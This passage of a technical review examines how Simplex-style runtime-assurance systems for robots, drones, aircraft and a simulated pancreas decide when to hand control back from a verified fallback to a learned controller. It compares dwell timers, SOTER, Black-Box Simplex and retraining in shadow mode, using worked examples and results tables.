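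The learned controller may take back control once the other aircraft is more than 20 metres behind, which takes 6.5 seconds if both fly at top speed. This release condition is tied more closely than most to the danger that caused the switch. In the model the other aircraft never turns around, so that danger is over when control returns.

### A delivery robot with a 12-second timer

The path-following robot of Jäger and colleagues can choose among several fallbacks, but it had a simpler predecessor with one fallback and a timer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* describes a wheeled robot that delivers parcels along a sidewalk two metres wide, so it must stay within one metre of its planned path. The learned controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on data from three standard controllers. The fallback, called pure pursuit, steers towards a point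 on the path one metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second, half the robot's top speed.

To find the fallback's recoverable region, the designers simulated it for 15 seconds on each of 100 random paths from each of 11,907 starting states. A run counted as successful if the robot got within 10 centimetres of the path and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds. From inside this region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 5 centimetres between decisions, so the designers reduced this limit to 0.631 metres so that the decision module would switch one step early.

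#### Fixed and average dwell times

The return rule is a dwell time. Control theorists also use an *average dwell time*, which allows some quick switches as long as they are rare enough overall. In the usual definition, the number of switches in any period of length *L* is at most

*N*₀ + *L*/*T*ₐ,

where *T*ₐ is the average dwell time and *N*₀ is an allowance for bursts. If *N*₀ is 1, two switches must always be at least *T*ₐ apart, so the rule is an ordinary fixed dwell time. A larger *N*₀ lets several switches come close together.

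The standard way to set *T*ₐ starts from an energy-like measure of how far the system is from its target. If each controller shrinks this measure at a rate λ and a switch can multiply it by at most μ, then *T*ₐ must exceed ln μ/λ for the shrinking to outweigh the jumps. For example, if a switch can quadruple the measure and it shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per second, *T*ₐ must exceed about 6.9 seconds. However, the theorem assumes that both controllers shrink the measure, and a learned controller isn't guaranteed to.

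The robot's designers discuss average dwell times but use a fixed one of 12.45 seconds, the longest that any simulated run inside the reduced region took to settle on the path. The dwell time applies only to the fallback, because a forward switch, from the learned controller to the fallback, can't be delayed.

#### The decision logic

At each control step, the decision module works as follows:

1. If the learned controller is driving and the robot is inside the reduced region, the learned controller keeps driving.
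2. If the robot has left that region, the fallback takes over and the decision module records the time.
3. Until 12.45 seconds have passed since then, the fallback stays in control, even if the robot is back on the path.
4. After that, control returns if the robot is inside the region. If it isn't, the fallback continues until it is.

The paper's general rule tests the state that the learned controller's next command would lead to, but the designers used the smaller region so that they didn't have to predict that state. The robot can be off the path when control returns, as long as it is inside the region. The timer is supposed to give it enough time to reach the path, because every simulated run had settled by then.

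#### What the experiments found

The designers ran eight controllers 30 times on each of two simulated tracks, a smooth curve and a 70-metre route with square corners. They also tested a second neural network, whose training they had stopped early, to see whether the fallback could contain a bad controller. The table gives average speeds and the greatest distance from the path.

| Controller | Curve: speed (m/s) | Curve: greatest deviation (m) | Corners: speed (m/s) | Corners: greatest deviation (m) |
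|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.498 | 0.202 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Trained network alone | 0.544 | 0.227 | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Trained network with fallback | 0.543 | 0.192 | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Undertrained network alone | 0.784 | 2.875 | 0.805 | 2.753 |
| Undertrained network with fallback | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.936 |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit (standard controller) | 0.995 | 0.337 | 0.949 | 0.734 |

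The fallback kept both networks within the one-metre limit on both tracks, but the undertrained network reached 0.936 metres, well beyond the simulated maximum of 0.681. The designers attribute this to sharp corners, which the simulated paths didn't include. The 12.45-second figure came from the same simulations, so it may not be the true worst case either.

On the curve, the trained network with a fallback was as fast as the network alone, and the designers conclude that the fallback wasn't needed there. On the track with corners, the combination was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed farther from the path. Much of this is due to the 12.45-second timer. At 0.5 metres per second, the fallback covers about 6.2 metres in that time, and the track's straight sections are 7.5 or 10 metres long. If the network triggers the fallback at a corner, it gets control back only for the last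 few metres before the next corner.

Regulated Pure Pursuit, an off-the-shelf controller related to the fallback, stayed within the limit on both tracks and was almost twice as fast as the combined system on the track with corners. For these tracks, the experiments support using the fallback to contain a bad network, but give little reason to use the network. The designers suggest that an average dwell time would let the learned controller drive more, but would require stricter monitoring.

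### A fallback that waits for data

To set a timer in advance, the designer must know how fast the system settles. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) works out dwell times for systems whose dynamics are unknown at the start. The systems have several *modes*, each with its own linear dynamics, meaning the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The motivating example is a patient who moves through a series of treatments. The doctor doesn't know in advance how the patient will respond to each one, and changing treatments too early could be dangerous.

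The algorithm learns the next mode when it enters the current one. It then has to choose a controller for the current mode and decide how long to stay. Each mode comes with a fallback that is known to be stable. On entering a mode, the algorithm uses the learned controller only if it has enough data about that mode:

(*n* + *c*)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2*dt*/δ).

Here *n* is the number of steps already spent in the mode, *c* a constant that lets the test be met sooner, *d* the number of state variables, *t* the current time and δ a small probability of failure. The parameter ζ, between 0 and 1/2, sets how quickly the algorithm reduces the random noise it adds to its commands in order to learn. At ζ = 1/4, which gives the best overall performance guarantee, the test becomes *n* + *c* ≥ (log(2*dt*/δ))⁴.

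If the test fails, the fallback runs until the system leaves that mode, but the data collected in that time still count toward approving the learned controller. The robot's 12.45 seconds in the fallback are not used to improve or assess its network.

#### Computing the minimum stay

The safety requirement is that the state's expected squared size at the next switch must be at most a fraction α of its size at the last one, plus a constant for noise. The minimum stay that guarantees this is

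τ = max{1, (ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η))}.

The formula comes from an energy function for each mode's controller. While the system stays in a mode, the energy shrinks by at least a fraction η per step, apart from noise. But the energy function may weight some directions of the state more than others. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is ρ for the current mode and χ for the next, and each ratio can increase the apparent size of the state. The system therefore has to stay in the mode long enough that ρ × χ × (1 − η)^τ ≤ α, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

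If ρ and χ are both 4, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the minimum stay is 33 steps. Doubling η to 0.2 cuts it to 16. The algorithm estimates these quantities from its data for learned controllers, and from an energy function for the fallback. But the equation for that energy function contains the true dynamics, which are supposed to be unknown, so a real system would need a bound instead.

#### The bound on fallback steps

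Chekan and colleagues also bound the total time in the fallback. Over a run with *m* modes and *s* switches, the number of fallback steps is at most

*m* × (log(2*d*τ̄*s*/δ))^(2/(1 − 2ζ)),

where τ̄ caps the length of a stay. In words, the total is at most proportional to the number of modes and grows only as a power of the logarithm of the run's length. The share of time in the fallback therefore shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

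The bound can be too loose to tell us much until a run is very long. With two modes, two state variables, stays of 25 steps, δ = 0.01 and ζ = 1/4, it allows about 230,000 fallback steps after 10,000 switches, or 92% of a run of 250,000 steps. After a million switches, it allows about 562,000 in 25 million, or 2%. The true number could be much lower, because the bound leaves out the head start *c*.

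The result also assumes that each mode's dynamics never change. If a wheel bends halfway through the run, the algorithm still counts data from before the damage as evidence for its learned controller.

### Where a timer goes wrong

The robot's timer measures how long the fallback needs to settle on the path. The cause of the trigger can last for a shorter or longer time than that.

Suppose the sidewalk has a 20-metre stretch of loose gravel on which the network steers badly and triggers the fallback after every 2 metres it drives. After the first trigger, at 2 metres, the fallback drives 6.2 metres before the timer runs out, so the network gets control back at 8.2 metres, still on gravel. It triggers the fallback again at 10.2 metres, gets control back at 16.4 and triggers the fallback a third time at 18.4. A 36-second hold would have taken the robot off the gravel after one trigger. Each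 extra trigger is another chance for the robot to meet a situation that the simulations missed, like the corner that took it to within 7 centimetres of its limit.

Checking the robot's position wouldn't help, because the fallback follows the path well on gravel and the robot is inside the region every time the timer runs out. The decision module would need information about the gravel. Auto GCAS similarly doesn't detect whether the pilot is unconscious, but it holds control so briefly that triggering again does little harm.

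Suppose instead that a passer-by bumps the robot and turns it away from the path. The disturbance ends at once, and after 4 seconds the robot meets the simulations' test for having settled. The timer keeps the fallback in control for another 8.45 seconds, during which the robot covers 4.2 metres. The trained network averaged 0.73 metres per second on the track with corners, and at that speed the same distance takes 5.8 seconds, so the timer adds 2.7 seconds. That delay is trivial for one bump, but on a route with a trigger at every corner it cancels most of the network's advantage.

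An average dwell time would do better in both cases. After the bump, the robot could return control at 4 seconds and use up some of its allowance for quick switches. On the gravel, repeated triggers would exhaust the allowance, so the next hold would have to be longer. Because the switch to the fallback can never be delayed, the decision module should return control only if the allowance would also cover an immediate trigger.

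## Returning control after a safety proof: SOTER and Black-Box Simplex

A timer limits how soon the learned controller can return. Another rule allows the return if even the controller's worst commands couldn't cause an accident before the decision module can step in. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, around this rule and tested it on a drone that patrols a city. They wrote that existing designs had no principled way to switch back to the learned controller.

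### Two regions, one inside the other

A SOTER module has a decision module that runs every Δ seconds, and the designer gives it two sets of states, a safe region and a smaller *safer* region inside it. Each time the decision module runs, it applies these rules:

- If the fallback is driving and the state is in the safer region, the learned controller takes over.
- If the learned controller is driving and any commands at all could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ seconds, the fallback takes over.
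- Otherwise, the same controller keeps driving.

For the safety proof, the designer has to establish three conditions:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
2. The fallback never takes the drone out of the safe region if it starts inside it.
3. From any state in the safer region, the drone stays in the safe region for the next 2Δ seconds, whatever commands it receives.

The proof shows that one of two things is always true. Either the fallback is driving and the drone is in the safe region, or the learned controller is driving and nothing it does in the next Δ seconds can take the drone out of that region. There are four cases to check:

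- **The fallback keeps control.** Condition 2 keeps the drone in the safe region.
- **The learned controller takes over.** The drone is in the safer region, so condition 3 covers the next 2Δ seconds, and the decision module runs again after Δ.
- **The learned controller keeps control.** The decision module has just checked that no commands could cause an exit within 2Δ seconds.
- **The fallback takes over.** The drone may now be less than 2Δ seconds from leaving the region. But the decision module made its last check Δ seconds ago, and that check covered 2Δ, so Δ seconds remain. The fallback runs at least once in that time, and condition 2 applies from then on.

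The last case is why the rule looks two periods ahead instead of one.

### How the return can fail

Desai and colleagues also require the fallback to bring the drone from anywhere in the safe region into the safer region in a finite time, and to keep it there for at least Δ seconds so that the decision module detects it. The safety proof doesn't need this condition, which guarantees that the learned controller gets control back.

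The braking rover shows what happens without it. If Δ is 0.1 seconds, the safe region is the fallback's recoverable region, and the safer region is as large as condition 3 allows, then the network may take over only if the rover's margin covers two steps of full acceleration. From a standstill, those steps use 6.4 centimetres of margin.

Suppose the rover is standing 6.5 centimetres from a wall with the network in control, and the network accelerates towards the wall for one step. The rover moves 1.6 centimetres, leaving 4.9. Two more steps would take 12.8, so the fallback takes over and brakes, and the rover stops 4.9 centimetres from the wall. That is less than the 6.4 centimetres needed to return control, so the network never regains it, even if its next command would have been to turn away. The automatic return rule has become a permanent latch because the fallback only brakes. A fallback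 that also turned the rover to face open ground would avoid this.

The rule can also cause too much switching. Condition 3 guarantees the learned controller only one period in control after it returns, because only Δ of the 2Δ seconds remain by the next decision. In the drone's obstacle-avoidance tests, Desai and colleagues used the largest safer region that condition 3 allows. This makes the return and forward thresholds identical and risks the same chattering as with the rover behind the cart. A smaller safer region would add hysteresis but would keep the fallback in control for longer. The framework leaves that choice to the programmer.

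The October 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues handles frequent switching without a dwell time. Their robot returns control once its state enters an ellipsoid in which switched-systems theory guarantees stability however often the controllers alternate.

### The drone tests

Desai and colleagues timed a drone flying between four waypoints. An off-the-shelf controller took 10 seconds on average but sometimes hit obstacles, and the fallback alone took 24. The two together took 14 seconds, keeping about 70% of the time the faster controller saved.

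They then simulated 104 hours of patrols, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The learned controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks averted 109 potential failures. There were also 34 crashes. Each time, the decision module had switched, but the computer didn't run the fallback soon enough, so condition 1 failed. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes.

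If the 34 crashes were in addition to the 109 successful rescues, about one takeover in four ended in a crash. The case for automatic return depends on the expected harm per trigger, which was substantial here despite the safety proof.

The drone also had a module for its battery. The fallback lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a landing, and the learned controller regains control once the charge exceeds 85%. These thresholds are far apart, so chattering isn't a concern, but the learned controller can't return until someone or something recharges the drone.

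### Is the rule too cautious?

Phan and colleagues object that SOTER's return rule is more conservative than necessary because it ignores how the learned controller behaves. The rover stuck at the wall is an extreme case. One of the rules they propose simulates the network and could have shown that the network was about to turn the rover away.

Because the rule is this cautious, the proof depends only on which commands the learned controller can physically give. Engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. Desai and colleagues put bugs into the drone's route planner so that some routes ran through obstacles, and the same theorem covered that module too. Simulating a learned controller also requires predicting its inputs, which is hard if it steers by camera.

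The objection applies at least as much to the forward switch. With the largest allowed safer region, SOTER returns control from every state in which the forward switch wouldn't immediately fire, so loosening the return rule would achieve nothing unless the forward test were loosened too. One way to loosen the forward test is to check the command the learned controller has proposed, instead of every command it might give.

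### Checking a command together with a backup plan

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, test the actual command, and they also drop the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance. Their decision module always keeps a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each time step works as follows:

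1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it into a full plan that starts with that command and is meant to end somewhere safe, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system stays within its limits throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the system carries out its first command, which is the learned controller's. If the plan fails, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

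A rejected learned controller regains control as soon as a plan that begins with its command passes the safety check, which can be at the next step. Earlier rejections don't add a dwell time or a stricter threshold for returning. If a check takes too long, the system follows the stored plan for that step and can return control when a later check finishes in time.

The system stays safe because the stored plan is always safe from the current state, and only another safe plan can replace it. The system needs one safe plan to start with, which for robots at rest can be to stay at rest. The decision module also needs an accurate model of the machine. If there are disturbances, it has to compute every state the machine might reach instead of running one simulation.

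Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. SOTER has no equivalent guarantee, because its worst-case test can override a learned controller that would not have done anything dangerous.

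### Fighter jets and crowds of robots

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, using simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly towards its centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed that system with two aircraft, and it made mistakes with more. The table compares the closest distance between any two aircraft when the networks acted directly and when the decision module checked their plans against a 1,500-foot limit.

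| Aircraft | Networks alone (ft) | With checked plans (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 277 | at least 1,500 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the jets on much wider detours. With 15, the jets flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

Checking plans takes a lot of computing. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. With 15 aircraft, a single processor could therefore look only about 7 seconds ahead between decisions, while an aircraft takes about 112 seconds to cross the 90,000-foot circle. Simulating each aircraft on its own processor would extend the lookahead to 110 seconds. Simpler machines need much less computing. For seven robots, the checks took about 2 milliseconds,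 even with disturbances.

In the tests, robots start around a circle and have to swap sides without colliding. Sheikhi and colleagues deliberately cut both controllers' calculations short so that some plans would be unsafe. In one run with 12 robots, the decision module rejected 10 plans. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

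The return rule caused a problem in larger groups. If a plan put even two robots in conflict, the decision module rejected it for the whole group, and all the robots followed the stored plan out of the circle. Soon a new plan would pass and the learned controller would return, but it would cause another conflict a few steps later. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which a system stays busy without making progress.

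Switching robots individually solved much of this. When a plan fails, the decision module replaces one conflicting robot's commands with that robot's commands from the stored plan and checks again, repeating until the plan passes. In the worst case, every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is known to be safe. The table shows the average share of robots that reached or nearly reached their targets.

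| Robots | Whole group switches | Robots switch individually |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Given the 8% figure, the successful run with 12 robots was probably a lucky one.

Another remedy is a return rule that limits the number of cycles. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) uses an energy-like measure of how far the system is from its goal. In each cycle of learned control and recovery, the fallback has to remove more of this energy than the learned controller may have added. For example, if the learned controller can add at most 3 units and the fallback must remove at least 5, each cycle lowers the total by at least 2, so a system that starts with 100 units can go through at most 50 cycles.

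### Blending the two commands

Sheikhi and colleagues call their method command blending, but each robot still follows one controller's command or the other's. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a model car instead steers by a weighted average of the steering angles from a neural network and a simple lane-following program. A reinforcement learning algorithm sets the weights, with a reward that rises with speed and falls as the car drifts from the centre of the track.

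In the tests, the network's weight settled at about 95% on straight sections and 80% in curves. The weight could change by only 5 percentage points per control cycle of about 0.13 seconds, so control returned to the network gradually, taking about 0.4 seconds to go from 80% back to 95%.

At 0.65 metres per second, the car with blended control left the track 3 times in ten laps, while the network alone left it 8 times in the curves. The lane-following program left it 10 times, so it couldn't be trusted as a fallback to rescue the car.

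Averaging also loses the safety proof, because a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal blend drives into it. The paper therefore recommends averaging only where breaking a limit is undesirable but tolerable. Switching robots individually avoids this problem because the decision module checks the combined plan before any robot follows it.

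### Extending the recoverable region during operation

Many needless switches happen because engineers have proved the fallback safe in only some of the states from which it can recover. Proof tools leave out other recoverable states because they overestimate how far the machine might stray. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small region proved safe and extend it while the system runs.

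When the learned controller's command would lead outside the region, the decision module tries to prove that the fallback could also keep the system safe from there. If the proof succeeds, the module adds the new states to the region and the learned controller stays in control. If it fails, the system looks for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and adds it to the fallback if it finds one. The fallback takes over only if both attempts fail, and the test runs again in the next control cycle.

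In one example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the learned controller tries to push it as high as possible. The initial region runs from −1 to 2.

- The learned controller proposes a move to 4. The fallback would bring *x* down safely from there, so the region grows to 4.
- It proposes a move to 6. The fallback reverses direction only below 5, so *x* would keep rising past 8, and the proof fails. A patch of two "down" commands brings *x* back to 4, and the region grows to 6.
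- Another repair extends the region to 8, the limit itself.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of two Formula 1 tracks, Spielberg and Silverstone. Each proof covered a box of states around the new one, so that fewer proofs would be needed. In a test of 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps, the smallest boxes needed 2,945 extensions and the fallback took over 123 times. Boxes four times as wide needed 803 extensions, but the fallback took over 268 times, because a proof about a large box fails if any part of the box is unsafe.

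The number of proofs fell after the first few laps and settled at about 40 per lap, since the car never started a lap in quite the same place. Checking a command against the existing region took about 10 milliseconds, but a new proof could take up to a second. If that is too slow, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the fallback drive while the proof runs in the background, so the result is ready next time. Repairs took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so they recommend doing them beforehand in a simulator.

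A larger region doesn't help when the learned controller keeps driving the system to the region's edge. In a test with two connected water tanks, one learned controller always kept the inflow high. The region soon stopped growing, and the system ended up switching rapidly between the controllers with the tanks nearly full.

### Overriding one command at a time

The network in *Learning When to Act*, from May 2026, chooses both a command and how long to hold it, from 0.04 to 0.4 seconds depending on the machine. Longer holds save communication and computing. Before each command, the decision module predicts how far the machine will have tilted by the end of the hold. If the tilt would exceed a threshold, the module replaces that one command with the fallback's and shortens the hold to the minimum. The network then chooses the next command without having to meet a return condition. One of its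 inputs indicates whether the last command was overridden.

On a cart balancing a pole, the network held each command for 0.308 seconds on average, compared with 0.212 seconds for a classical method, and the fallback intervened on only 0.04% of steps. When the system's mass was 30% lower than the designers had assumed, the fallback intervened on 13.91% of steps and the average hold fell to 0.201 seconds, but the pole stayed up.

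The override also helped the network learn. Across three machines, networks trained with it held their commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as networks trained without it. Replacing the override with a penalty for unsafe commands led to violation rates of up to 35%.

The proof behind the override shows only that a fallback command doesn't increase an energy-like measure in a simplified model of the machine. It doesn't show that the tilt stays below the threshold. Even this limited result doesn't hold for a simulated drone moving in three dimensions. With commands held for 0.04 seconds, the shortest hold allowed, the fallback is unstable in the simplified model, and errors can grow by about 19% per step.

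The network flew that drone without any overrides, even with its mass 30% higher or lower than planned. Those flights tested the network but not the fallback's ability to recover the drone. A latch would be a poor choice for this drone because it would keep the unstable fallback in charge after an override.

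## Retraining the learned controller before it returns: the Neural Simplex Architecture

Most of the return rules so far give control back, unchanged, to the same controller that triggered the fallback. The Neural Simplex Architecture (Phan and colleagues, 2019) retrains the learned controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. The aim is to return control to the network "with high confidence that it will not repeat the same mistakes".

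### Training on commands that the machine never carries out

While the fallback drives, the network keeps receiving the machine's state and proposing commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. This is called *shadow mode*. A component called the adaptation module simulates one step of what each proposed command would have done, and gives the result a score. For the rover, the score is:

- −20,000 if the command would have triggered the forward switch
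- +10,000 if the rover would have reached its target
- −1 − 20 × the remaining distance to the target in metres, in all other cases

Three metres from the target, the network loses 61 points for an ordinary step. It loses as many points for triggering the fallback as for about 330 of these steps, or 33 seconds of driving, so it scores higher by taking a long detour to avoid the trigger.

The module stores each result in a pool of samples and updates the network once for every step the fallback is in control. When the network is in control, the module still collects samples but doesn't update the network. Retraining worked better when Phan and colleagues collected samples at every step, and when they added random noise to the proposed commands, because both made the samples more varied. The noise is harmless because commands in shadow mode never reach the motors. Phan and colleagues also kept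 the network's original training samples in the pool, which made retraining more stable.

A simpler method would be to train the network on what the fallback did. Phan and colleagues rejected it because the network might imitate the fallback and lose its better performance. In a related experiment on the inverted pendulum, they trained networks from scratch for a million steps with two standard algorithms. In one version, the fallback's command replaced each command that would have led outside the recoverable region, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command with a penalty attached, and the run then ended safely.

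In 1,000 test runs of up to 500 steps, every network trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties never did. Replacing bad commands with random safe ones worked just as badly. Training on replacements likely fails because a network that sees only safe commands gets no information about which commands are unsafe. The result may not hold for every machine, since the network in *Learning When to Act* did better when trained with overrides than with a penalty.

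### The switching rule

At each step, the decision module applies three lines:

1. If the network was driving and its proposed command meets the forward switching condition, the fallback takes over.
2. If the fallback was driving and the return condition holds in the current state, the network takes over.
3. Otherwise, the same controller keeps driving.

Phan and colleagues propose two return conditions. One simulates the network. Write *F*(*s*, *a*) for "command *a* in state *s* would trigger the forward switch", π(*s*) for the network's command in state *s*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state one step later. Starting from the current state *s*ₜ, the decision module computes the path

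*s*′ₜ = *s*ₜ, *s*′ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*′ₖ, π(*s*′ₖ)),

and returns control if *F*(*s*′ₖ, π(*s*′ₖ)) is false for every *k* from *t* to *t* + *T*. The pendulum and the simulated pancreas use this rule with *T* = 10. Because π is the network as retrained so far, a network that would trigger the fallback again within ten steps doesn't regain control, but further retraining can change that even if the machine hasn't moved.

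The other condition returns control if the machine is far enough from every state in which the network would trigger the forward switch. With *d* as a measure of distance between states and ε as the required distance, Phan and colleagues print it as

sup{*d*(*s*ₜ, *s*′) : *F*(*s*′, π(*s*′))} > ε.

The supremum, "sup", is in effect the largest value in a set, so the formula compares ε with the distance to the *farthest* triggering state. A rover about to hit one rock would satisfy it as long as there was another rock on the far side of the field. The distance from a point to a set is the infimum, in effect the smallest value, and the formula should read

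inf{*d*(*s*ₜ, *s*′) : *F*(*s*′, π(*s*′))} > ε.

The version Phan and colleagues published in 2020 has the same misprint. The misprint shouldn't have affected the experiments, because the rover's actual rule uses the distance to the nearest obstacle and the other two systems use the simulation.

### The rover's two thresholds

The rover in the experiment has to stay 20 centimetres from any obstacle, and it keeps another centimetre in reserve because an obstacle can stick out slightly between two of its 32 distance sensors. The forward switch fires if the network's command would bring the rover, one step later, closer to an obstacle than

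0.2 + 0.01 + *v*²/(2*a*) metres.

At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the braking distance is 0.2 metres and the threshold is 0.41 metres. Control returns when the nearest obstacle is at least

*m* × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 metres

away, where 0.8 × 0.1 is the farthest the rover can travel in one step. With *m* = 5, this is 0.81 metres, whatever the rover's speed. Even if the network then drives straight at the obstacle at top speed, it has five steps, or half a second, before the forward switch fires.

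Once the fallback has braked the rover to a stop, it picks a random safe direction, turns the rover, and drives that way until the rover is far enough from every obstacle or has to brake again. If the fallback could only brake, the rover could stop in front of a wall and never meet the condition for returning control to the learned controller.

### What retraining did for the rover

Phan and colleagues ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and controlled the system for 70,974 steps in total, which gave the same number of updates. They then tested the network without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run if the network triggered the forward switch. The table also includes networks that got more of the original training instead.

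| Network | Triggered the forward switch | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more steps of original training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 3 million more steps of original training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

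Retraining clearly worked better than continuing the original training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to its samples, which come from places where the machine gets into trouble, while the original training starts from random positions. Comparing the number of updates exaggerates the gap, though, because the module collected samples at every step of all 10,000 runs. If those runs lasted about 140 steps each, like the test runs, they produced about 1.4 million new samples, which is enough to replace the whole pool but still less than half the data from the 3 million extra steps.

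In the model from the section on the original Simplex, a permanent latch is worthwhile only if a trigger is evidence that the learned controller is worse than previously thought. Here a trigger leads to retraining, which produces a better controller. The original network triggered the fallback about once in 1,390 steps, and the retrained one about once in 18,300. With that model's invented gain of 0.7 per step, the original network is worth using only if the harm per trigger is below about 970, and the retrained one only if it is below about 12,800.

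The improvement was slow. Runs that used the fallback spent an average of 156 steps in it, or about 16 seconds, and the first 20,000 updates only reduced triggers from 100 to 79 per 1,000 runs. One spell in the fallback would therefore have changed the network very little on average, and the gains built up over hundreds of runs. The network may have improved faster in the exact situation that caused a trigger, but Phan and colleagues didn't test that. There is therefore little evidence that the rover's network won't repeat its mistake right after it regains control. The return condition doesn't check for this either, because it depends only on the distance to obstacles.

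### The pendulum and a simulated pancreas

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the networks for their other two systems so there would be mistakes to correct. On the inverted pendulum, the fallback took over in 28 of 2,000 runs, and only once in the last 1,000. Tested alone, the original network gave an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did.

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin automatically. The simulated version covers only the insulin needed between meals and should keep glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback's only action is to turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 with the pump off, and the forward switch has to happen while the state is still recoverable. Turning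 the pump off doesn't protect against high glucose, so this design needs some way to turn it back on.

The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When the networks were tested alone, the original gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402, mostly because runs lasted longer. A test run ended at the first unrecoverable command, so the original network lasted 217 steps on average and the retrained one the full 500. Reward per step rose only from about 3.8 to 4.8.

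Phan and colleagues count 61 updates to the pancreas network, which is inconsistent with their rule of one update for each step in the fallback. The 250 runs with a takeover should have produced at least 250 updates.

All the scores in these comparisons are for networks running without a fallback, so they measure the effect of retraining. The experiments can't show how much performance the return rule adds, because Phan and colleagues don't compare a system that returns control with one whose fallback stays latched.

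### Does the choice of return rule affect safety?

Phan and colleagues claim that it doesn't, and their claim depends on requiring that the return condition never be true when the forward switch would fire. They need this requirement because the second line of the switching rule doesn't check the forward switch, so on the step when control returns, the network's command goes straight to the motors. Both of their return conditions meet the requirement once the supremum is corrected.

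A plain timer can return control to the network when it is unsafe to do so. Suppose the fallback is driving the rover at 0.64 metres per second, 0.44 metres from a rock, when the timer runs out and the network commands full acceleration towards the rock. One step later the rover is 0.368 metres away at top speed. The fallback takes over again and brakes, but the rover stops 16.8 centimetres from the rock, inside the 20-centimetre limit. Checking the forward switch on the return step as well would prevent this.

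Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove what it takes for safety not to depend on the learned controller. In their design, a gate works out a set of safe commands before each step, and the machine carries out the learned controller's command only if it is in that set. Otherwise the fallback acts. The learned controller has no other route to the motors. The probability that the machine ever breaks its safety limits is then at most

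α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where αₜ is a bound on the chance that the set at step *t* contains an unsafe command and η covers the risk that the safety case for the fallback is wrong. With a one-in-a-million error at each of 10,000 steps and an η of 0.001, the bound is 1.1%. It stays the same if someone retrains or replaces the controller in the middle of a run.

In the classic Simplex setting, the decision module knows the exact state and has an exact rule, so every αₜ is zero and only η remains. The return rule matters when the αₜ are above zero, because risk then builds up over the steps in which the gate can let a command through. A permanent latch stops this buildup, while an early return lets it continue.

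#### When the model is wrong

When the model of the rover is wrong, the return rule affects safety. If ice halves the rover's deceleration, it needs 40 centimetres to stop from top speed instead of 20. The forward switch is still set for 20, so the rover could stop just 1 centimetre from the rock. Each takeover at high speed risks another close call, and the return rule determines how many takeovers there are. The return rule also affects safety when the fallback starts late, as it did in the drone crashes under SOTER's return rule.

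Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can observe the full state. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate can do without this. Suppose a command is safe on dry ground but unsafe on ice. Let α be the chance that the gate lets unsafe commands through on ice, β the chance that it refuses this command on dry ground, and δ a measure of how well the sensors can tell the two surfaces apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

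α + β + δ ≥ 1.

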